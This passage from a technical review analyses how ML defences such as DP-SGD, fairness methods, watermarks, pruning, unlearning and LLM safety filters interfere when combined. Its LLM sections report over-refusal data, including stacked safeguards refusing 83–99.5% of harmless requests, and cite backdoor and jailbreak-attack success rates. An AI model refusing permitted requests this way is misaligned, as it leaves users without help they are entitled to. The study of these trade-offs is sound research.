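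The equalised-odds penalty that Duddu and colleagues use is also difficult to combine with DP-SGD. DP-SGD has to clip each record's gradient separately, but the penalty compares averages over whole groups, so it doesn't split into a separate loss for each record.

*Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova et al., 2022) attributes the unequal losses mainly to the change in the gradient's direction. Suppose ten majority examples each have a gradient of length 1 pointing east, and one minority example has a gradient of length 10 pointing north. Their sum points north-east. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of 1 shortens the minority gradient to 1, and the sum then points almost due east, so the model learns little from the minority example.

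Their repair, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, preserves the direction of the sum by scaling the gradients by a common factor as far as possible. In the example, dividing all eleven gradients by ten keeps the sum pointing north-east. But this makes the sum about a seventh as long as ordinary clipping does, so the same noise would disturb it more. Esipova and colleagues nevertheless report that their method reduced the performance each group lost to privacy and removed the difference between groups.

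Fairness methods can also weaken privacy. To measure or correct unfairness, the model's owner usually has to collect sensitive information such as sex or race. Cresswell also cites experiments in which fairness training made models memorise more about small groups. In other work he cites, fairness training protected against standard membership inference attacks but made models more vulnerable to attacks that took group membership into account.

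### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two theorems, by Cummings and colleagues in 2019 and Agarwal in 2021, show that privacy and fairness can be incompatible in a strict sense. Both concern pure differential privacy, where δ = 0. A short version of the argument uses a training procedure with these properties:

- It satisfies differential privacy with a finite ε and δ = 0.
- Whatever the training data, the classifier it returns is certain to be fair on those data.
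- The classifier is more accurate than one that gives everyone the same label.

No procedure can have all three. Changing one record can divide the probability of returning a particular classifier by at most e^ε, so a probability above zero stays above zero. We can turn any dataset into any other of the same size by changing one record at a time. So if the procedure might return a classifier for one dataset, it might return it for every other dataset of that size, and the classifier has to be fair on all of them.

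Only a classifier that gives everyone the same label passes this test. Suppose a face classifier labels one young man's photograph "young" and one young woman's "not young". In a dataset where all the young men look like him and all the young women look like her, the gap between the groups is 100 points. If the two photographs with different labels show people of the same sex, any photograph of someone of the other sex will have a different label from one of them, and that pair can be used to build the same kind of dataset.

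Cummings and colleagues proved their impossibility result for exact equality of opportunity, which requires that people who deserve the favourable label have the same chance of getting it in both groups. Agarwal extended it to approximate fairness. The example shows why allowing a small gap between the groups doesn't help, since the gap in the example is the largest possible.

The theorems matter little in practice for ordinary DP-SGD. Its Gaussian noise could in principle produce any set of parameters from any dataset, so it can't guarantee fairness with certainty either. But the unfair outcomes may be extremely rare. Under pure differential privacy with ε = 3 and 10,000 records, for example, the probability of learning a given classifier from one dataset can be as low as e^−30,000 times the probability of learning it from another. Cummings and colleagues also showed that learning can be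 both private and accurate if fairness only has to hold approximately and with high probability.

*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) lists several methods that aim for demographic parity, equalised odds or equality of opportunity in private models. In 2019, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov judged that such work had not yet produced a practical way to train neural networks that are both fair and private. The unequal accuracy losses they measured result from how DP-SGD works, and the theorems don't explain them.

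### Robustness, fairness and the decision boundary

*Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran et al., 2022) argues that robustness and fairness require moving the decision boundary in opposite directions. A robust classifier keeps as many examples as possible too far from the boundary for an attacker to push them across it. A fair classifier may have to move the boundary closer to a group it classifies easily to reduce errors in a harder group.

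In an invented example of this effect, a classifier has to separate two equally common classes using a single number x. In both classes x is normally distributed, with mean +1 and standard deviation 1 in the spread-out class, and mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5 in the compact class. The classifier chooses the spread-out class whenever x is above a threshold, and an attacker can move x by up to 0.5. Fairness here means equal error rates for the two classes.

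| Goal | Threshold | Error, spread-out class | Error, compact class | Average error | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest clean accuracy | −0.17 | 12.1% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 25.3% |
| Highest robust accuracy | +0.12 | 18.9% | 1.3% | 10.1% | 23.0% |
| Equal errors | −0.33 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 28.6% |

The robust threshold lies further from the compact class, where a small shift brings many examples within the attacker's reach. This lowers accuracy on the spread-out class by another seven points. The fair threshold lies closer to the compact class, which makes the classifier easier to attack.

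Tran and colleagues prove that the average distance between the examples and the decision boundary shrinks as the fairness penalty gets stronger. In our example it shrinks only slightly, from 1.07 for the most accurate threshold to 1.06 for the fair one, compared with 1.11 for the robust one. The number of examples within reach changes much more, and it matters more than the average distance.

Bu and Zhang use the same kind of model to explain how DP-SGD can add robustness. In ordinary training, the spread-out class has more high-loss examples, and their large gradients shift the boundary in that class's favour. Clipping limits this shift, so the boundary can end up closer to the robust position. In this model, limiting the shift improves robustness but harms the harder, spread-out class, which fairness training would help.

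Reweighted adversarial training tries to make robustness fairer by giving each group k a weight w_k in the adversarial loss:

$$\min_\theta \sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in k}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}\ell(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Giving the spread-out class a larger weight moves the threshold back in that class's favour. At the robust threshold in the example, the error rate under attack is 35.1% in the spread-out class and 10.8% in the compact class. Weights that equalise these rates bring both to 25.2%, but they also return the threshold to about −0.17, where it was without any defence, so the average gain from robust training disappears.

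The conflict may be milder in a neural network, which has many parameters to adjust rather than a single threshold. Cresswell cites a 2022 study by Sun and colleagues in which carefully chosen methods improved both fairness and robustness. But if the owner also wants differential privacy, clipping will undo much of the reweighting.

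## Why does a defence's effect depend on which others are present?

A defence acts on whatever dataset or model the earlier defences have produced, and later defences then act on its result. The same defence can therefore help in one combination and do harm in another. If T is the set of other defences present, the effect of adding defence D on a metric m is

$$\Delta_T(D) = m(T \cup \{D\}) - m(T)$$

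which is the comparison with the matched combination. A defence with ten possible companions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such effects, even before anyone varies the order. A test of the defence on its own measures just one of them, the case where T is empty.

### Correcting the same bias twice

Fairness methods illustrate this well because each one pushes the model in a known direction. Nagireddy, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning*, chained up to three of them: one that changes the training data, one that changes the training and one that changes the finished model's decisions. They ran nine such pipelines on seven datasets about people, including mortgage applications and criminal records, with six types of model. Their main metric was disparate impact, the ratio between the two groups' chances of a favourable decision:

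$$DI = \frac{P(\text{favourable} \mid \text{disadvantaged group})}{P(\text{favourable} \mid \text{advantaged group})}$$

Suppose a model approves 30% of the disadvantaged group and 60% of the advantaged group, a ratio of 0.5, where 1 is ideal. A method called reject option classification takes the applicants the model is least certain about, approves those from the disadvantaged group and rejects those from the advantaged group. If this shifts each group's approval rate by ten points, the rates become 40% and 50%, and the ratio improves to 0.8. But if an earlier method has already brought the rates to 45% and 48%, the same shifts give 55% and 38%. The ratio is then 1.45, and the model is unfair to the advantaged group.

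The experiments showed a similar pattern. In some models, a change to the training data raised the ratio from below 0.6 to nearly 1. Adding a second method then often overshot and made these models substantially unfair in the opposite direction. Where the change to the data left the ratio below 0.8, adding reject option classification improved it every time, but adding a change to the training process did not improve it.

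A model's initial unfairness doesn't explain every result. Nagireddy and colleagues also combined reject option classification with grid search, which trains a series of differently weighted classifiers and keeps the best one that meets the fairness limit. The combination made models fairer on German credit data, US census data and US mortgage data. On data about bank accounts in Africa, it overcorrected badly, even though the model was initially quite unfair. They conclude that no combination is best in general.

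The implementation matters too. Reject option classification can be set to aim for equal approval rates while grid search aims for equalised odds, so the two pursue different definitions of fairness. Nagireddy and colleagues advise users to choose matching goals. If the goals differ, a poor result may come from the settings rather than from an incompatibility between the methods.

Explanation quality, meaning how well explanations matched the model's behaviour, also fell after one fairness method and fell further with each additional one. The explanations came from LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction to estimate how much each attribute contributed. For one Black defendant, race slightly raised the original model's predicted chance of reoffending. After the first correction, race lowered it, and the later corrections strengthened this effect, although the first had already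 made the model almost fair. The quality scores cover only ten people per dataset, so small differences between pipelines mean little.

### Interactions among three defences

The interaction contrast for two defences has an extension to three:

$$\begin{aligned} I(A,B,C) = {} & m(A,B,C) - m(A,B) - m(A,C) - m(B,C) \\ & + m(A) + m(B) + m(C) - m(\text{none}) \end{aligned}$$

The three-way interaction among defences A, B and C is the interaction between A and B in a model that has C, minus their interaction in a model that doesn't. It is zero if the defences' individual effects and pairwise interactions fully account for their combined effect.

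The table shows clean accuracy in two invented cases. In both, no defence has any effect alone, and the three together cost 4.5 points.

| | None | Any one | Any two | All three | Three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs conflict slightly | 90 | 90 | 88.5 | 85.5 | 0 |
| Only the trio conflicts | 90 | 90 | 90 | 85.5 | −4.5 |

In the first case, each pair loses 1.5 points, which is below the 2% limit that Sharma and colleagues use for a noticeable change. Someone who tested every pair would find no conflict. But three defences contain three pairs, so the losses add up to 4.5 points. Five such defences contain ten pairs and would lose 15 points.

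A set of defences can fail even though every pair passed, because losses too small to fail any one pair can add up. This can happen without any special three-way effect. An owner could avoid the problem by summing the measured pairwise losses instead of counting the pairs that pass.

The second case is harder to foresee, because measurements on pairs cannot reveal it. Confirming it also takes many training runs, because the three-way formula uses eight models and the random variation in all eight adds up. If accuracy varies by one point between runs, reducing the standard error to half a point takes more than 30 runs of each model.

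### Tracing a loss to the smallest combination

Sharma and colleagues built Landseer to search large numbers of combinations for interference. The software makes a separate graph for each defence, which they call the focus tool. The graph for defence C works as follows:

1. Each node is a combination that includes C. The root is C alone.
2. A vertical link joins two combinations if one has exactly one more defence than the other.
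3. A horizontal link joins two combinations that have the same defences in a different order.
4. Landseer stores the matched combination, without C, alongside each node and compares their metrics.
5. The search starts with the largest combinations. If one shows interference, Landseer checks the combinations directly above it, which have one defence fewer.
6. If one of those also shows interference, the search continues from there. If none does, Landseer records the current combination as the source.

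In the first invented case, the search starts with A, B and C together. Adding C to A and B lowers accuracy by three points, from 88.5% to 85.5%, which exceeds the limit. Adding C to A alone or B alone lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points, so Landseer identifies the combination of all three as the source. It would identify the same combination in the second case, where adding C lowers accuracy by 4.5 points. The method therefore finds the smallest combination with a noticeable loss, but it can't distinguish a real three-way interaction from several small pairwise losses.

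The search can also miss a conflict. In the published procedure, Landseer tests a smaller combination only if a larger one that contains it shows interference. Suppose A and B conflict, but every larger combination containing them includes a defence that compensates for the damage. The search then never tests the pair on its own, so an owner who wants only A and B won't learn from it that they conflict.

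Landseer sorts its findings into three categories. Pairwise interference is a change that appears when exactly two defences run together. Ordering interference appears only when a set of defences runs in a particular order. Global interference means that a defence changes other defences' metrics whenever it is present.

### When the order matters

The pipeline fixes much of the order, since nobody can prune a model before training it, but defences within the same stage can often be applied in any order. Two defences in one stage allow five possibilities: neither, either one alone, or both in either order, so two such stages allow 25.

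Sharma and colleagues tested both orders for two defences that act before training. One deletes outliers from the dataset, and the other adds a white-square watermark to a tenth of the images. With only these two, the order made no noticeable difference. It did matter once they added defences at later stages:

| First | Second | Later defences | Watermark accuracy, compared with the reverse order | Outlier detector's score |
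|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier removal | Watermark | Pruning | More than 5% better | 2–5% worse |
| Outlier removal | Watermark | Adversarial training | More than 5% better | No change |
| Watermark | Outlier removal | Input-cleaning autoencoder, pruning | Worse | 2–5% better |

In all three cases, the watermark worked better when outlier removal came first. Sharma and colleagues don't explain why, but with their settings the detector flags about a tenth of the images. If the watermark is added first, some of the flagged images may carry it. Ordinary training can probably still learn the mark from the remaining images, but pruning and adversarial training make it harder to retain, so losing some marked images could have a larger effect. Counting how many marked images the detector deletes would test this explanation.

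The changes in the detector's score are harder to believe. The detector runs before training, so swapping the two defences should change its score by the same amount whatever comes later. But it fell with pruning and stayed the same with adversarial training. These changes are below 5%, so differences between runs may explain them.

The order in which defences are applied can matter in language models as well as in image classifiers. *Defenses at Odds* (2026) reports that reversing the order of two defences in a language model can change whether they conflict.

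### The same kind of defence at another stage

Sharma and colleagues also compared defences that have similar aims but act at different stages. In each row below, the companion stays the same and the other defence changes:

| Companion | Earlier option | Later option |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Outlier removal before training: both metrics improve by more than 5% | Pruning after training: conflict |
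| Watermark | Outlier removal before training: no change | Pruning after training: conflict |
| Fingerprint | Adversarial training: conflict | Input-cleaning autoencoder after training: no change |
| Explanations | Outlier removal before training: explanations get worse | Pruning after training: no conflict |

An owner who wants adversarial training appears better off dealing with suspicious data before training than pruning the model afterwards. But neither stage is better in general, since acting before training works better in the first two rows and acting afterwards works better in the last two.

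The rows also differ in more than the stage. Outlier removal and pruning are different techniques, and Sharma and colleagues score outlier removal by how well it ranks outliers but pruning by attack success. A fair test of the stage's effect would need one technique that can run at both stages.

The difference in metrics could hide a failure in the second row. If watermark accuracy stays the same after outlier removal, the detector has left enough marked images for the model to learn the white square, and it would probably leave enough of an attacker's white squares too. Pruning conflicts with the watermark partly because it is better at removing this kind of trigger, so outlier removal may protect less against backdoors even though it looks compatible with the watermark.

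### Results from larger combinations

Landseer's combinations, about 700 in total, were all built on the same small image classifier. Watermarking and outlier removal, which are applied before training, and adversarial training and DP-SGD, which are applied during it, each showed interference in over 95% of the combinations that included them. Sharma and colleagues infer from this that defences at later stages may be easier to combine.

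The figure is less informative than it looks because it includes improvements as well as losses, and also the drop in clean accuracy that a defence causes on its own. The drop that DP-SGD usually causes could exceed the limit by itself in nearly every combination, whether or not the other defences made it worse.

Some later defences, such as fingerprints and explanations, only read the finished model, so they can't damage the other protections. An owner can't get the same benefit by moving adversarial training to a later stage, because it would still change the model.

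Sharma and colleagues give three examples of global interference, all using the same chain of five defences: watermarking, outlier removal, adversarial training, an input-cleaning autoencoder and pruning.

| Defence added | Already present | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | The other four | Falls |
| Fingerprint | All five | Rises by more than 5% |
| Explanations | All five | Rises by more than 5% |

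The first result could be a real effect of the other defences. The autoencoder improved robust accuracy by more than 5% when combined only with adversarial training, but lowered it in the longer chain. The autoencoder slightly changes every image before the classifier sees it, and a pruned classifier may tolerate such changes less well. The published results don't show how large the reversal is.

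The other two results can't be effects of the added defences. Neither the fingerprint nor the explanations change the classifier, the autoencoder or the attack, so robust accuracy should stay exactly the same, as it did when Sharma and colleagues combined the fingerprint with the autoencoder alone.

The most likely explanation is that the two versions were run or evaluated differently. For example, the test might have bypassed the autoencoder once another deployment tool was in place. That would fit the direction of the changes in the table, since the autoencoder had lowered robust accuracy and bypassing it would raise accuracy again. The software could also have used a different trained model. Checking whether both measurements used identical model files and test images would settle the question.

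These examples aren't global effects either. A global effect is supposed to appear whenever the defence is present, but Sharma and colleagues say that these three defences show the effect only in this arrangement. If the autoencoder's effect is real, it is an interaction among several defences.

### Are pairwise checks enough?

Duddu and colleagues argue that an owner can check any number of defences for conflicts by testing them in pairs. They recognise only two causes of conflict. A later defence can remove a weakness that an earlier one needs, or it can overwrite the earlier one's changes. Each cause involves just two defences, so if there are no other causes, a set can't conflict unless one of its pairs does.

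For defences at different stages, the method checks every pair and rejects the whole set if any pair conflicts. For defences at the same stage, it tries every order and checks each defence against the one directly before it. When it finds an order without a conflict, it treats that sequence as a single defence and compares it with those at the next stage.

Under these rules, checking only neighbouring defences is enough to catch conflicts between the first and third. Within a stage, the result of each check depends only on whether the later defence makes a global change, so a third defence that would overwrite the first also fails the check against the second. A stage can therefore contain at most one defence that makes global changes, and it has to come first.

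The rules are weakest in their assumption about causes. They give a yes-or-no answer and don't add up small losses, so they would pass the first invented case. They also can't predict a conflict whose cause appears only when three defences are present. The two causes don't cover every pair either, since the face classifier's fingerprint failed under fairness regularisation.

Landseer's results don't refute the pairwise argument, however. Each of its ordering examples combines a watermark with pruning or adversarial training, and Sharma and colleagues also found that watermarks conflict with each of these. The five-defence chain contains both conflicts. A pairwise check would reject all of these combinations, so none of them is a case where every pair passes but the whole set fails. The check would not show, though, that one order preserves the watermark much better than the other if the owner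 combines the defences anyway.

### The three-defence trials

Duddu and colleagues tried six sets of three defences to show that larger combinations can work. These are the results on the face classifier, where "answer watermark" means the one that falsifies 0.2% of the answers:

| Defences, in order | Clean accuracy | Protection metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, attribution, answer watermark | 74.34% | Robust accuracy 39.21%, convergence delta 0.17, watermark accuracy 73.33% |
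| Fine-tuning, attribution, answer watermark | 79.42% | Attack success 66.74%, convergence delta 0.52, watermark accuracy 77.14% |
| Pruning, attribution, answer watermark | 67.04% | Attack success 1.85%, convergence delta 0.17, watermark accuracy 81.90% |
| Data watermark, fairness regularisation, attribution | 77.53% | Detection 100%, equalised-odds gap 0.00, convergence delta 0.01 |
| Data watermark, fairness regularisation, answer watermark | 79.17% | Detection 100%, equalised-odds gap 0.00, watermark accuracy 73.33% |
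| Fairness regularisation, pruning, attribution | 69.42% | Equalised-odds gap 8.12, attack success 0.13%, convergence delta 0.05 |

Most of these values are either better than the single-defence baselines or close enough to them that chance could explain the difference. For example, the answer watermark scored 78.10% alone, with a standard deviation of more than nine points.

But the trials were easy to pass, because every set includes attribution, the answer watermark or both, and neither changes the owner's model. Only one defence changes the model in the first three sets, and two do in the other three. The trials show that an owner can add tools that read the model or alter a few answers, but they don't test three defences that all change the same model.

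In the first set, as mentioned earlier, adding the answer watermark raised the convergence delta on Fashion-MNIST from 0.22 to 0.96. Without adversarial training, adding the watermark only moved it from 0.12 to 0.11. Among models with attribution, the contrast between the other two defences is therefore

$$0.96 - 0.22 - 0.11 + 0.12 = +0.75$$

Lower values are better, so this looks like severe interference that would not be expected from either pair. Under Duddu and colleagues' rule, it makes the whole set a conflict.

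The size of the change makes a real interaction unlikely. The watermark falsifies only 0.2% of the answers, so to raise the average delta from 0.22 to 0.96, it would have to add about 370 to the delta for each falsified answer. The standard deviation was only 0.14, so variation between runs isn't a good explanation either. The researchers may have calculated the explanations on a different model or with different settings.

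The perfect fairness scores are also suspicious. Fairness regularisation alone left an equalised-odds gap of 10.89. When Duddu and colleagues combined it with a white-square watermark in the training data, the gap was exactly 0.00 in all five runs, both in two pairs and in the two sets above. A classifier with about 78% clean accuracy is unlikely to treat two groups identically in every run. The researchers may have measured the gap on images containing the watermark, which makes the model give almost everyone the same label.

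In the last set, attribution appears to help another defence only because of a single bad run. Attack success was 20.21 ± 39.90% with fairness regularisation and pruning alone, and 0.13% with attribution added. Attribution can't remove a backdoor, but five runs can produce the first figure if pruning worked almost perfectly in four and failed completely in one.

A stronger trial would use three defences that each change the model and are compatible in every pair. In Duddu and colleagues' experiments on the faces, only the data watermark, the backdoor watermark and fairness regularisation form such a set. They haven't published a result for all three together. Both watermarks used the same white square as their trigger, so the trial would also need a different trigger for each to show whether the model can distinguish them.

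## Does interference also occur in large language models?

Defences also interfere with one another in large language models, but the evidence is more limited than for image classifiers. It comes from openly available models with at most 27 billion parameters, so it may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

Clean accuracy has two counterparts in a language model. One is task performance, which researchers often measure with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The other is how often the model answers harmless requests. A false refusal happens when the model or a filter rejects a harmless request, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program.

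### Editing, unlearning and compression

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested 417 combinations of changes to finished models. They mainly used Llama-3 8B, with further tests on Mistral 7B Instruct and Yi 1.5 9B Chat. The changes were of three kinds:

- **Knowledge editing** corrects individual facts. Its main metric, edit success, runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the model gives the new answer.
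- **Unlearning** tries to remove dangerous knowledge. The metric is accuracy on 3,260 four-choice questions about biosecurity and cybersecurity, where the ideal is 25%, the same as guessing.
- **Compression** deletes parameters or stores them with fewer bits. It isn't a defence, but nearly all deployed models undergo it, so a defence has to survive it.

If κ is a score for which higher is better, and A→B means that A comes first, the two measures of a combination are

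$$\text{order-free error} = 1 - \max(\kappa_{A\to B},\, \kappa_{B\to A}), \qquad \text{order sensitivity} = |\kappa_{A\to B} - \kappa_{B\to A}|$$

The published formula has a minimum instead of a maximum, but only the maximum fits the description and the results. Together the two measures give the score in each order:

| Method that edits facts | Combined with | Edit success, better order | Edit success, worse order |
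|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Wanda (deletes 25% of weights) | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning | GPTQ (stores weights in 4 bits) | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning | Unlearning by RMU | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning | Unlearning by gradient difference | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Fine-tuning | Unlearning by gradient ascent | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make unwanted text less likely, and gradient difference also trains it to preserve its predictions on other text. RMU instead disturbs the model's internal representations of the dangerous topics.

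In the last row, order hardly matters because the edits fail either way, so low order sensitivity doesn't mean that two changes are compatible. Order-free error includes any error that a method makes on its own, so measuring interference still requires the single-defence baseline.

When Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined MEMIT with Wanda, the order in which they applied the two changed edit success by 0.24 but made no measurable difference to MMLU scores, so MMLU scores did not reflect some of the damage.

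Editing and unlearning come closest to a pair of protective changes. Kolbeinsson and colleagues conclude that editing doesn't stop a model from forgetting, except when the unlearning method is gradient ascent. This holds for RMU, where accuracy on the dangerous questions stayed between 28% and 32% with every editing method and in either order. It is less convincing for gradient difference, where accuracy was 30% in one order and 54% in the other when the edits were made with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

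A likely cause of the interference is that the later change overwrites the earlier one, which also happens in classifiers. In line with this, pruning a model after editing it by fine-tuning or LoRA destroyed the edits much faster than pruning it before editing.

### Two defences that both encourage refusal

*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that accept images as well as text. One defence fine-tunes the model on safety examples, and another adds text to the prompt reminding the model to be responsible. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on two benchmarks, with the interaction contrast in the last column. Higher percentages are better in every row.

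| | Neither | Reminder | Fine-tuning | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MOSSBench** | | | | | |
| Harmless requests answered | 97% | 96% | 88% | 72% | −15 |
| Harmful requests refused | 14% | 32% | 50% | 61% | −7 |
| **MM-SafetyBench** | | | | | |
| Harmless requests answered | 98% | 96% | 95% | 93% | 0 |
| Harmful requests refused | 6% | 12% | 20% | 56% | +30 |

The same two defences conflict on MOSSBench but help each other greatly on MM-SafetyBench. One difference between the benchmarks is that MOSSBench's harmless requests are designed to look harmful.

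Long and colleagues explain such results by treating refusal as a classification. The model refuses when its refusal probability reaches 0.5, and both defences raise this probability for harmful and harmless requests alike. Suppose a harmless request starts at 0.30 and each defence adds 0.15. The model answers with one defence, at 0.45, but refuses with both, at 0.60. It would also refuse a harmful request that started at 0.30, which is the desired result. How much the combination helps or harms therefore depends on how many requests of each kind start just below the threshold. Chained fairness methods overcorrect in much the same way.

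Long and colleagues recommend pairing a defence of this kind with one that helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, for example by having it analyse the user's intention first. On MOSSBench, the model refused 51% of harmful requests and answered 86% of harmless ones when the reminder was combined with intention analysis. It answered more harmless requests than with the reminder and fine-tuning, but the two methods still interfere, since the model answered 96% and 99% of harmless requests when each was used alone.

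### Stacked filters

Many applications put separate filters around the model, one checking requests and another checking answers. If either filter can block an exchange, their false refusals accumulate. For two filters A and B that each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests,

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = 0.02 + 0.02 - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

Two filters that each wrongly block 2% of requests will together wrongly block 2% if they make all their mistakes on the same requests, and 4% if they never make the same mistake. If their errors are independent, the overlap is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%, so they block 3.96%. Ten such filters with independent errors would block 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

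This is a drawback, but it isn't harmful interference. If the filters act independently, the contrast for the share of harmless requests answered is 96.04 − 98 − 98 + 100 = +0.04 percentage points. It can't be negative for filters that only block, because at worst their separate losses add up.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured both sides of this trade-off for a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no judgment, to score each request for harmfulness. They blocked requests that scored 0.9 or more. For scores between 0.3 and 0.9, they also had Jev review Qwen's answer.

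| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Request filter at 0.9, no review | 47 of 720 | 4 of 250 |
| Request filter at 0.9, with review | 40 of 720 | 10 of 250 |
| Request filter at 0.5, no review | 17 of 720 | 27 of 250 |

Adding the review stopped seven answers to harmful requests and six to harmless ones. But a second filter need not increase false refusals overall, because the owner can then make the first one less strict. The two-filter system refused fewer harmless requests than the single filter at 0.5, but it also answered more harmful ones. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned both designs to the same rate of false refusals, the two-filter design was slightly better on the data used for tuning, but not consistently better on new data.

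A request counts as "answered" here if the user received anything other than a refusal. In a manual check of 40 answers the unfiltered model gave to harmful requests, six were safe.

### When a stack refuses more than its parts

The simple formula fails if a safeguard also changes how the model writes its answer. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) combined seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B. Four inspect the request or the model's internal activity, and a fifth, a guard model, classifies requests and answers. The other two change how the model generates its answer. One adds a prompt that encourages refusal, and the other runs the model on several slightly altered copies of the request and takes a majority vote.

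| Harmless requests refused | Matched set (100 requests) | OR-Bench (400 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8% | 16% |
| With the guard model only | 26% | 35% |
| Refused with at least one of the seven, each tested alone | 60% | 90% |
| Expected if the seven refused independently | 81% | 97% |
| All seven running together | 83% | 99.5% |

In the matched set, the complete stack refused 23 requests that the model had answered when each safeguard was used alone. Filters that only block can't cause such refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute them to the two safeguards that change the generation, which together can cause refusals that neither causes alone. They also suggest that the safeguards reading the model's internal activity then see an altered generation, but this is doubtful because, in the order they describe, those safeguards check the original request before any of the changes.

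The independent estimate of 81% is too high because it counts the model's own 8% refusal rate seven times, once for each safeguard. If the model always refuses the same eight requests and the safeguards' additional refusals are independent, the expected total is about 68%. The measured 83% then exceeds the prediction by 15 points instead of two, so the safeguards' mistakes overlap less than Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude.

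The extra refusals added very little protection. In tests with requests optimised to get past the defences, the guard model alone reduced the share of successful attacks from 74% to 3%. With all seven safeguards, the share was 2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily to begin with, the seven safeguards together refused every harmless request.

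### Watermarked text

A text watermark marks what the model writes, so that a detector can later recognise it as machine-generated. Unlike a backdoor watermark, it needs no trigger. A common method, KGW, uses a secret key and the preceding tokens (words or parts of words) to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step, and makes the green ones more likely. The detector counts the green tokens, G, in a text of T tokens and computes

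$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

where γ is the share of green tokens expected in unmarked text. If γ is 0.25, a text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. Finding 80 gives z ≈ 4.9, which is strong evidence of a watermark.

Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, measured how this affects models that have had safety training. Answers became less truthful in all four of the main models. The effect on refusals varied:

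- **Phi-3-Mini** became more cautious. Its false refusals rose by 14.2% with KGW and by 43.5% with a second method, the Gumbel watermark.
- **Qwen2-7B** became less cautious. False refusals fell by 7.0% and 9.1%, while unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9%.
- **Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B** gave more unsafe answers, with hardly any change in false refusals.

The Gumbel results are surprising because the method preserves the model's original probabilities when averaged over all possible keys. But an owner normally uses one key at a time. The method derives its random numbers from the key and the last few tokens, and in a chat model the same few tokens usually come just before every answer. A single key could therefore make many answers more likely to start with the same word, such as "Sorry". Repeating the experiment with many keys would test this explanation.

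As a remedy, Verma and colleagues generate two to four watermarked answers to each request and return the one that a separate reward model scores highest. This largely restored truthfulness, safety and helpfulness without making the watermark harder to detect. Generating the extra answers takes more computation, and the researchers had to add randomness to the Gumbel method, which then lost its exact guarantee about probabilities. Choosing the best of several answers would probably improve an unmarked model too, so the remedy may compensate for the interference without removing it.

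### Parameters that serve two protections

Duddu and colleagues suspected that pruning damaged robustness because of shared parameters. In *The Tug of War Within*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose a similar cause for a conflict between fairness and privacy in language models. They define privacy as refusing to reveal personal information and fairness as avoiding discriminatory answers. They measure each as the share of relevant questions that the model handles appropriately.

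Fine-tuning all the parameters of Qwen2-7B raised its privacy score from 74.1% to 79.0% but lowered its fairness score from 66.8% to 54.2%. Two other models showed the same trade-off. On Llama-2-7B both scores fell, which looks more like general damage from fine-tuning than a trade-off. These experiments apply one change and measure two protections, so they show a side effect of that change rather than interference between two defences.

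Qian and colleagues' alternative, SPIN, needs no training. It estimates the importance of each weight w from its size and the gradient of the loss ℓ:

$$I(w) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,w\,\nabla_w \ell\,\big|$$

This approximates how much the loss would change if w were zero. SPIN sets to zero the weights that are among the most important for both fairness and privacy, except those that are also important for general tasks. On Qwen2-7B, this raised fairness to 75.0% and privacy to 84.5%.

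The improvement is consistent with shared weights causing the conflict, but doesn't prove that they do. Qian and colleagues compare SPIN with fine-tuning as a separate way to improve the original model. A more direct test would be to fine-tune a model with the shared weights held fixed and check whether fairness still falls.

### Pairs that still need testing

No published work seems to measure how private fine-tuning affects a language model's refusals. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites work showing that models fine-tuned with DP-SGD can still perform competitively on tasks if developers choose the settings carefully. This result doesn't establish whether such models still refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

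The classifier results suggest that DP-SGD might weaken refusals on rarely mentioned dangers, as it weakened watermarks with few triggers. But if thousands of training examples all teach the model to decline, that behaviour may be common enough in the data to survive, as radioactive data did.

Unlearning combined with safety training also seems untested. The two could support each other, because a model that lacks dangerous knowledge has less to reveal if it fails to refuse. They could also conflict, if the model needs some of that knowledge to recognise a request as dangerous. Kolbeinsson and colleagues included two chat models in their experiments but didn't measure refusals.

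None of these language-model experiments combines adversarial training with DP-SGD, or a backdoor watermark with backdoor removal. It is therefore unknown whether these conflicts, which are among the best documented in classifiers, are as severe in language models.
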